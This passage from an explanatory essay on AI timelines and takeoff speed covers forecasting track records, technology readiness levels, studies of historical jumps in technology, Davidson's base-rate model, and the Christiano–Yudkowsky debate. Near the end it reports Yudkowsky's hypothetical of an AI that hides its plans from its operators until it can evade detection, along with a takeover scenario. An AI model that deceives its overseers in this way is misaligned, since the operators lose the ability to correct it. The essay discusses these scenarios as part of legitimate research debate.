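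The leniency matters more because of how Brooks words his predictions. A forecast of "no earlier than 2032" fails only if the event happens before 2032, so if a forecaster discounts early arrivals, hardly anything can count against him. Brooks is harsh on himself in the other direction. He calls his electric-car prediction "way too optimistic", although "no earlier than 2027" is still literally correct. His overall verdict of slight optimism therefore depends a lot on how he grades. A fairer summary might be that he was right about slow deployment across the country and wrong about how soon one city would have taxis that passengers treat as driverless.

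### What fills the gap between demonstration and service

Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong by assuming that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. With driverless cars, much of the gap between demonstration and deployment came from rare situations where the car still needs a person. The companies don't publish how often their cars ask for help, but Brooks reports a belief that they do so every few miles.

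During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions while they waited for help from remote staff. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. Each such worker reduces the savings from not having a driver, which is why Brooks regards the rate of human intervention as the key measure of whether these services will succeed.

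Real-world testing adds to the delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A driverless car, or an AI agent that books travel, has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from those failures. Developers must wait for that data, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

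The result so far is a real but modest business. Waymo had about 1,800 cars in August 2025, according to estimates based on its public statements: 800 in San Francisco, 500 in Los Angeles, 400 in Phoenix, 100 in Austin and 36 in Atlanta. At the start of 2026 it had annualised revenue of about $350 million and had promised to open in five more American cities that year. Its nearest rival, Amazon's Zoox, was giving free rides in small parts of two cities. General Motors had shut down Cruise, the early leader, in December 2024.

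Other technologies went from prototype to mass use much faster. Germany launched more than 3,000 armed V-2 rockets in the eight months after the weapon entered service in September 1944. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, growth that Brooks says he did not foresee. Both rockets had a buyer who badly wanted them, and neither had to win over the public first. The German military was fighting a war, and SpaceX itself was the customer for about half of the Falcon 9 launches.

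AI companies are in a similar position when they use AI for their own research, because they can tolerate its mistakes and fix them in-house. Ajeya Cotra argued in the exchange with Christiano and colleagues that large gains could come first in lightly regulated work that customers never see, such as software and hardware research. The long delay with driverless cars is therefore a better guide to AI doctors than to AI programmers. It is least useful for predicting AI that does AI research, which matters most for a fast takeoff.

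The absence of a prototype can be more informative than its presence. In 2022 a market report predicted that flying taxis (electric aircraft that take off vertically) would bring in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. Brooks looked for a video of one carrying people on the kind of trip the report described and found none. Revenue in 2025 was zero. A business that is supposed to be large in three years should already have a working prototype. This test is useful for predictions about deployment but not about first demonstrations, since Wilbur Wright had no powered aeroplane in 1901, two years before he and his brother flew one.

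Even a real prototype may give almost no information about when a technology will be ready for practical use. In 2001 a quantum computer factored the number 15, demonstrating a method that could in principle break much of the encryption used online. By late 2024 the record was a number with 35 binary digits, while commercial encryption relies on numbers with at least 1,024.

### Technology readiness levels

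Engineers describe a prototype's progress more formally with technology readiness levels, which NASA devised to judge whether a new component was mature enough for a mission. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the concept works. At level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the technology has succeeded in actual missions.

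In *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo applied the readiness scale to AI. They added a second dimension for generality, because the name of an AI technology can cover anything from a narrow tool to a very broad ability. On their charts, narrow versions of a technology reached high readiness levels, while general versions stayed much lower.

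Waymo's driverless taxi service in San Francisco probably deserves a 9, provided the rating allows for remote help. A car that can drive anywhere in any weather would rate lower, and at the start of 2026 Waymo had given no date for serving cities that get a lot of snow. A single rating for "driverless cars" would hide that difference, and a single rating for "AI" would hide a similar one. A chatbot on sale to millions of people is at the top of the scale as a chatbot, whatever its rating as a prototype of human-level AI.

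The levels put stages in order but don't measure how long each one lasts. The 1995 minivan had arguably reached level 6 for steering on motorways, but a forecaster who knew that still couldn't have told whether driverless taxis were five years away or thirty. Whoever assigns a level also has to know what the finished technology will be. That is easy for a rocket valve but hard for human-level AI, where people disagree about whether today's systems are an early version of it.

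### Are language-model agents prototypes of human-level AI?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. If agents are prototypes of human-level AI, that partly answers whether anyone will see it coming, because hundreds of millions of people have already used closely related programs.

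In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Nate Soares of MIRI summed up the two positions by comparing AI to aviation. Christiano's position was that AI had already had its Wright Flyer in AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and that the years since correspond to the slow progress from first flight to commercial aviation. Yudkowsky thought a future system could simply start being generally intelligent, without precedent, as the Flyer started to fly. Christiano thought current and future AI differed in degree, and that ordinary improvements would probably close the gap.

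AI agents have strengthened Christiano's case since 2021. Genewein and colleagues list moving a large program from one programming language to another among the recent feats, and this is intellectual work that companies pay people to do. It also fits Christiano's expectation that a large industry would sell useful but flawed AI before human-level AI existed. Yudkowsky could answer that AI has not yet reached the threshold he has in mind, and nothing agents have done so far rules that out.

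Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models cannot reach human-level AI. He argues that a system that learns mainly by predicting text doesn't acquire a good enough model of the physical world to plan reliably in it. He wants to build systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions instead. If he is right, a language model is like the hot-air balloon, which carried people into the sky in 1783 but which nobody could have improved into an aeroplane.

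Brooks is also sceptical, arguing that language models produce something that sounds like an answer and that their usefulness depends on the mechanisms engineers build around them to keep them in check. He accepts that coding assistants have made real progress, in what he calls a narrow field. He doesn't expect an AI to have even a mouse's sense of continuing from one day to the next before 2030, or a robot to understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050. He thinks successful work on world models, LeCun's preferred remedy, could have real impact, but he complains that people are jumping to solutions before they understand the problems.

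Brooks has good reasons to doubt that robots will soon climb unfamiliar stairs or help an elderly person out of bed, but human-level AI doesn't require either if it is defined by intellectual tasks. His point about memory is more relevant. Most intellectual jobs involve learning from last month's mistakes, and in January 2026 he judged that language models still lacked the kind of memory, and probably the continuous updating, that this requires.

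If agents are prototypes of human-level AI, agents with the same basic designs should keep handling longer and more varied work with less and less human intervention. The first human-level system would probably come from a company that already sells agents, and measurements of today's systems would be a reasonable basis for a timeline. If LeCun is right, extra spending will keep improving performance on text and code, but failures in planning and in understanding the physical world will persist. Human-level AI would then require a different design, which might come from a small group and might at first do worse than language models on the usual tests. Timelines based on current agents would be too short, but the arrival of human-level AI could be more of a surprise.

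How often people have to intervene is a useful test here, as it is with driverless taxis, although companies are no more willing to publish the figure. A mixed outcome would be harder to score. If developers added a lasting memory and a learned model of the physical world to a language model, and the combination reached human level, both sides could reasonably claim to have been partly right. Lilienthal's gliders are hard to score for the same reason, because the Wright brothers built on his example but had to discard his data.

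## How often technology has jumped ahead of its trend

Under the random walk that Farmer and Lafond fitted to solar prices, ten years of typical progress in a single year is practically impossible. The atomic bomb was a far bigger jump, but one case doesn't show how common such jumps are. From 2015 to 2020, the research group AI Impacts looked for more examples, hoping to find a base rate that forecasters could apply to AI.

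### Turning a jump into years

Researchers at AI Impacts gathered about 90 suggestions of technologies and trends that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on the group's website and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for a quantity that each invention should have affected and that had historical data. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several possible measures for a cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, including cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth and the number of workers injured. The researchers favoured measures that looked likely to contain a jump and had readily available data, and they left out pointless ones.

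To express a jump in years, they compared each new record with the trend before it. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years early. If a measure stood still for a century and then made a century's worth of progress at once, that would not count as a jump, because the measure would only be back on trend.

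AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged, without a formal statistical test, that it was a clear departure from an established trend. Many historical records are so sparse or erratic that a new point will often be far from any line drawn through the old ones, and the label is meant to separate those cases from real surprises.

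Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that caused large robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
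- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Five more events caused moderate robust jumps. Another 48 put some measure at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess from earlier trends, but those trends were too unclear for this to be strong evidence of a jump.

The group's published totals differ slightly. Grace's post gives 37 trends in its introduction and 38 in its summary, and the main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), gives 38. The main page also lists ten large robust events and 53 others, of which five are moderate and 48 are unclear. Those 63 events produced 88 discontinuities, because one event can cause discontinuities in several trends. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, for example, did so in both passenger travel and military deliveries. AI Impacts kept the same counts when it updated the page in March 2021.

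### The atomic bomb and the Great Eastern

Researchers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, the best rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons rated around 4,500. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old pace. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace, and other ways of fitting the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

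After 1945, explosives kept improving faster than they had before. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) notes that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, which means explosive power had doubled another ten times in 15 years.

The jump disappears when explosive power is measured per dollar. In 2014 money, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The plutonium bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by then. The TNT price excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb, so the real gap was smaller. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons were a cheaper source of explosive power.

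AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. The wider data fit this idea. The 16 trends in single product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six trends closer to a product's overall purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3, none of them large. Six trends are too few to prove much, though.

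The Great Eastern shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the curve a forecaster fits to past data. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used British warships instead. On an exponential trend, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and by that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. The ship was a commercial failure that never filled its holds, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

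Some jumps were predictable. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. It couldn't fly that far, and aeroplanes kept getting faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. In 1919 their range reached the 1,600 miles or so needed, and the record speed roughly quadrupled. AI Impacts counts that as a jump of 351 years. Forecasters could have predicted it by plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings alone.

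### What share of technologies jump?

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust jump. This figure is almost certainly too high for technology in general, because the researchers sought out trends that seemed abrupt. They call it a loose upper bound. It is loose partly because they examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

The yearly rate is much lower. An average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, or about 1% per decade. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02% per year, because a few trends include thousands of early years with poor data.

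The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that hadn't been compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, read about each one and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big and assumed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%.

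The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that a third of apparent jumps are large and robust. Sempere took that figure from AI Impacts' 32%, which is a share of trends rather than of apparent jumps. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies and found large robust jumps in three, which provides a small check. Sempere's own judgements are another source of error. He suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many, but he also thought AI Impacts' test was too strict where data are poor, as with the fall in book prices after the invention of printing. So 8% could be too high or too low, but it is a better starting point than 32% for a technology picked without regard to jumps. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about 30%, based on his forecasting experience rather than any formal method.

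Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes these figures hard to apply to AI. Explosives were improving so slowly before 1945 that a century of progress amounted to a gain of about 15%. If a measure doubles every year, ten years of progress is a gain of about a thousandfold, and a century is a gain of about 10^30. So AI could improve alarmingly fast without producing even a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts studied two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either. The largest jump in chess was four years, made by a program in 2008. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was also a few years ahead of trend, but that trend was based on only two years of earlier data.

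A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace warns that the pattern was a quick observation that someone should check. The pattern also isn't universal. The Pyramid of Djoser began a century of ever taller pyramids, but nobody built anything taller than the last record holder for nearly 4,000 years.

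### Small steps in ordinary products

Jumps equal to a century of progress are rare, but even ordinary products improve unevenly. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They tracked individual specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and defined the frontier in each year as the highest 99th-percentile value so far. They counted an advance as substantial if the frontier improved by more than about 26% from one usable year of data to the next.

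They examined 29 hand-picked specifications in detail and found 63 episodes, meaning unbroken runs of years with substantial advances. Of these, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Most of the steps were modest, and only 18 episodes remained when M'Hamdi and Jeong raised the threshold to a 2.5-fold improvement. For a specification that had been improving by 10% a year, a 26% step equals about two and a half years of progress, and a 2.5-fold step slightly less than ten. AI Impacts would not have counted either as a discontinuity.

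It is less clear that the advances really come in bursts. The data are annual, so a leap in one week looks the same as a year of steady improvement. If a specification has too few records in some years, a gain that built up over several years can also appear as a single advance. The frontier is also defined so that it can rise but never fall, which tends to make progress look like a series of steps.

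Starting each window at an advance inflates the 79.3%. The first year must include a gain of more than 26%, while the next two can include any gain or none, so the first year would usually account for most of the improvement even if gains occurred at random.

Chance could also explain why 77.8% of episodes lasted a single year. In a wider set of 204 specifications, a substantial advance occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. If advances came at random at that rate, only 11% of episodes would continue into the next year, and about 89% would last a single year. The actual share is lower, so advances may cluster slightly in neighbouring years, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of specifications. M'Hamdi and Jeong accept that showing a real pattern of bursts would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

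They also tried to predict which specifications would advance in the coming year. One model used four facts about the frontier's own history. Another added 20 indicators from the catalogues, such as product mix and competition between manufacturers. The researchers trained both on earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. When the larger model put the chance of an advance between 20% and 30%, advances followed only 10.7% of the time. The catalogues lack prices and sales figures, which might have helped.

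Incremental technologies seem to move in steps, at least in electronics, and most of the steps are small. When a new AI model beats the previous one by a wide margin, that alone is weak evidence that AI progress is unusually abrupt. The frontier can advance without much change in what people use. For the typical specification, only about 1.5% of the products on offer came within a quarter of the frontier.

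### A base rate for something that has never happened

Human-level AI has never been built, so forecasters can't count past arrivals the way they count jumps in existing trends. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) derived a probability of AGI using only the fact that researchers have been trying to build it since 1956 and have not succeeded. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He considers what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

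Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies that somebody in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, so Davidson concludes that Laplace's rule is much too optimistic.

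His solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first try. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next try is

1 / (N + n/v)

The parameter v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and a small v lowers it faster. Davidson favours values between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, each failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction. To get the chance of success over several tries, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failing at each one and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success within the next k tries comes out as

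k / (N + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central choice for the chance of success on the first try is 1/300, counting each calendar year as one try. If no existing system meets his definition, there had been 70 failures by the start of 2026. The chance is then 1/370 for 2026 alone and 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years from 2026 to 2035.

The starting value matters most. With a first-try chance of 1/100 the ten-year probability is 5.6%, and with 1/1,000 it is 0.9%. Seventy years of failure have only lowered the central estimate from 1/300 to 1/370, so a very low forecast comes mostly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The starting date matters less. Counting only from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain became affordable, raises the central ten-year figure from 2.6% to 3.0%.

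The definition of a try can substantially affect the forecast. Switching from years to months makes little difference if the forecaster adjusts the starting value to keep the same chance of success over, say, the first 20 years. But Davidson's estimates rose when he instead defined a try as a given percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so each coming year contained many tries. In 2021 his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research work and 15% when he counted computing power.

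For example, suppose growing effort meant that each of the next ten years contained four tries, while the past still contained only 70. The ten-year probability from 2026 would then be 40/409, or nearly 10%, almost four times the figure from counting calendar years. Davidson combined the different versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

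A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objected that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone its probability. Research does build on itself, so a year of it is not much like a roll of a die. Davidson replies in his report that the trials needn't be real. The method needs a reasonable probability distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take, and the formula is one way to produce it. He also tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his main model to within a factor of two.

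A more serious limitation in 2026 is that the method ignores how capable AI already is. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Lowering the figures for that reason is harder to defend now that companies sell AI systems that do paid intellectual work. The method also doesn't address how suddenly AGI would arrive, since it gives the same 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 whether AGI would come by small steps or in one jump.

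### Which past technologies is human-level AI like?

Davidson chose his starting value by comparing AGI with four groups of past or possible achievements. The last column shows the results of his formula for the ten years from 2026.

| Comparison | First-try chance | Ten-year chance from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | 2.6%, or 7.8% |
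| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

He considers the first group the most relevant. His list has 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years, but it leaves out projects that failed or are still going, which would make the record look worse. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. For the third group, he counts only two past events and admits that there may be no development with an impact comparable to AGI.

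The second group is a check on the others. A comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* similarly argues that the method should also work for other technologies in these groups, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. If every such project had a generous starting value, a forecaster would have to expect frequent world-changing inventions. Davidson gets his limit of 1/100 by supposing that scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 will arrive per decade.

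The same dispute affects the base rate for jumps. In AI Impacts' data, 11 of the 16 trends in product features had a large jump, compared with three of the eight in technical features and none of the six in overall product performance. A forecaster could start from 69% if they think human-level AI resembles a record for ship size, or near zero if they think it resembles overall performance. Overall performance seems the closer match, because human-level AI means competence at most intellectual tasks rather than a high score on one. But the trends are not a random sample, so even the right group would not give a reliable percentage.

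Shah and Bensinger disagreed about whether general intelligence needs a new principle. If it does, nuclear weapons may be a better comparison than inventions in general. Two of the ten large robust jumps, nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor, came soon after major discoveries in basic science. But Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries of similar importance, and AI Impacts did not check most of them for jumps. It did check penicillin and found no jump in American syphilis deaths or in the number of cases.

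## Arguments for and against a sudden arrival

A forecaster who starts from a low base rate for jumps can still depart from it, given a good enough argument about AI in particular. AI Impacts looked for such an argument and reported in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018, last updated 2020) that it had found no compelling reason to expect a large discontinuity in AI more than in any other technology. It noted that many thinkers disagree, and it treats the question as open.

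AI Impacts' verdict concerns only one meaning of "sudden", a jump far ahead of the trend. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates "sudden emergence", in which human-level AI appears abruptly, from an "explosive aftermath", in which AI improves extremely fast once human-level AI exists. People often argue for both at once, but either could happen without the other. The arguments from human evolution and from a missing insight mainly support a sudden emergence, while those from self-improvement and unused computing power mainly support an explosive aftermath. The verdict has less bearing on the arguments for an explosive aftermath, because progress can be very fast without a large jump.

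### A machine that designs better machines

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for a sudden arrival. He imagined that people build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, that machine could design a better machine than people could, and the new machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

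Good's premises imply a series of better machines, but not how quickly they would arrive. If each new design takes twice as long as the one before and brings the same gain, progress slows down. This is the main reply to Good, and there is plenty of evidence that research gets harder. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to keep progress at the same rate. Similarly, an AI ten times better at research might progress no faster because the next improvement is ten times harder.

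Christiano's related objection is that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 with the example of a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, then after 10,000 generations fewer than one in 20,000 is left. If the average is 1.001, there are almost 22,000 times as many as at the start. So a mediocre self-improver and a great one might have nearly the same design.

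The comparison with a reactor leaves out how long a generation lasts. A generation in a reactor lasts a fraction of a second, while an AI generation that includes training a new model from scratch can take months, since the longest training runs now last three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasters have neglected this "generation time" even though it plays a pivotal role. He also finds that growth heading for infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can still be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a definite date.

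Good's argument would be seriously weakened if AI did nearly all AI research and progress didn't speed up. Partial automation is a weak test, because the tasks left to people could be slowing everything else. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. An unchanged pace of progress would be little evidence against an intelligence explosion at 26%, but serious evidence at 95%. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of a possible discontinuity. They suggest that anyone expecting a long timeline should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

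### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo summarizes the argument as saying that humans became much more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with earlier progress. Yudkowsky adds that natural selection can't have changed many genes in that time. It was selecting for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet the brain it produced could also design nuclear power plants. He concludes that there are points in the design of minds where a small change brings a huge gain in general ability, and that AI developers could reach one.

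Christiano replies that traits evolution selects for tend to improve smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, but developers do select AI systems for it. If general ability is valuable, they will build a weak and clumsy form of it as early as they can, then improve it.

Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano has given a reason why AI might differ from evolution, but hasn't shown that AI can become general enough to transform the economy without soon becoming general enough to do everything else. Yudkowsky concedes that current training methods, which adjust a neural network in many tiny steps, may follow a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano describes. Ngo wrote his post to criticise Christiano's response, but ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

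The evolutionary case shows that minds with human generality are possible and that a fairly small biological change was enough to produce them from something like a chimpanzee. It is much less informative about speed, because there is only one example and nobody knows how to convert a few million years of evolution into months or years of AI research. Much of humans' lead over other apes also came after human biology had largely stopped changing, as people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. Language models learn from that knowledge during training, so AI developers have already used one of the things that made human progress so fast.

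If AI reached human breadth through steady gains, with no jump in its general ability, the argument would fail for AI. Nothing observed before then could refute it, because the threshold might still lie ahead.

### One missing idea or many small ones

A missing insight is one way such a threshold could arise in AI. Researchers might already have most of the parts of a human-level system, which would remain limited until somebody found the last one and everything started working at once. Yudkowsky's examples include two systems from DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but broke the trend in playing strength. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins so well that it shocked specialists who had already been surprised by the first AlphaFold.

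The economist Robin Hanson has argued against Yudkowsky's case for a sudden arrival since 2008. He thinks most innovation comes in many small pieces, and that a capable mind depends more on having a large stock of them than on one brilliant overall design. Competing teams also copy and buy one another's improvements, which makes it hard for any project to get far ahead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the heir to this position and says he revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones.

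The recent history of AI mostly supports Hanson's view. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. They attribute this largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

However, Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer brings large gains in systems trained with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains in systems trained with little. An important idea can therefore look minor when someone first tries it. If computing power grows steadily, the benefit should still appear over several generations of systems, but a company that suddenly tried the idea at a much larger scale could get a bigger surprise.

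If developers reach human level by enlarging and patching current designs, then doing so didn't require a missing insight. A single new idea that put AI many years ahead on a wide range of unrelated tasks, with no extra computing power, would be evidence against Hanson's view. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 don't qualify, because each was a leap in one field.

### Computing power waiting for the right program

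Human-level AI could arrive suddenly if the last obstacle is software. While researchers looked for the right program, computers would keep getting cheaper and companies would keep buying more of them. By the time someone found the program, there would already be enough hardware to run a huge number of copies or to run it very fast. The world could go from no human-level AI to millions of copies almost at once.

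Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run enough copies to do the work of about 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, but even the low estimate is two million, while leading AI companies employ thousands.

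The weakest point of the argument is the calculation's assumption that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems. Companies are racing, so the first to reach human level may do it with a system that uses far more computing power for each day's work. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the calculation gives 20,000 researchers instead of 20 million. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate a thousandfold reduction takes about five years, so the workforce would grow quickly but not suddenly, unless the new researchers made costs fall faster.

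The argument for a sudden arrival was stronger when AI research used only a small part of the world's computing power. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and AI companies use much of their remaining hardware to serve customers. They could switch that hardware to research, but they would lose revenue.

The hourly cost of the first AI to match a good human researcher would be an unusually clear test of this argument. The argument looks strong if the AI costs a few cents an hour, but if it costs more than the researcher, there is no large stock of spare computing power to run millions of copies of it.

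### Christiano's slightly worse system

Christiano argues that AI will arrive gradually because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of a decisive AI would have almost as large an effect. He concludes that AI will already have changed the world a great deal before anyone builds a decisive system. He therefore predicts that output will double over four years before it first doubles in one, which is his test for gradual arrival. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He thinks AI that can produce 50% annual growth will probably come years, rather than months or decades, before AI that can produce 100%.

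One argument against a sudden arrival relies largely on how investors behave. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on a system that would earn huge profits in the meantime. Christiano expects people to see that opportunity and take it. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

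He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so he is less certain than the argument might suggest.

In 2021 Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system would come before human-level AI, but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. His example was a driverless car that handles 99% of road situations. He thinks the step from technology to abilities can be abrupt, and so can the step from abilities to effects in the world.

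Another of Yudkowsky's replies is harder to answer with economic history. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators might behave well because it would expect them to catch it, and act only once it was sure it could hide everything. A small gain in ability would then cause an enormous change in behaviour that would not show in the trend in ability.

Yudkowsky also thinks laws and institutions will keep a slightly worse AI from transforming the economy. Immigration rules still apply however good translation software is, and designing vaccines faster makes little difference when approval takes most of the time. So he expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules. In his main scenario, that AI would then kill everyone.

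Christiano's test could also be misleading. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI might progress gradually but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until very late. For example, suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows fourfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After three years, output is 79% higher than it was four years earlier, so it hasn't doubled over four years. The next year it more than doubles. This would count as a fast takeoff under the test, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

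Economic growth figures could count against either Christiano's view or Yudkowsky's, but probably only late in the process. Christiano's view would look wrong if AI companies had systems that could do nearly all intellectual work while the world economy was still growing at about 3% a year. Yudkowsky's would look wrong if AI doubled world output over four years and people were still in charge. Smooth progress on technical measures wouldn't count against Yudkowsky's view, because he had already said that people would always be able to find precursors in hindsight. Apart from a bet about a mathematics olympiad, the two found few near-term questions on which their predictions clearly differed.

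### Adoption at the pace of institutions

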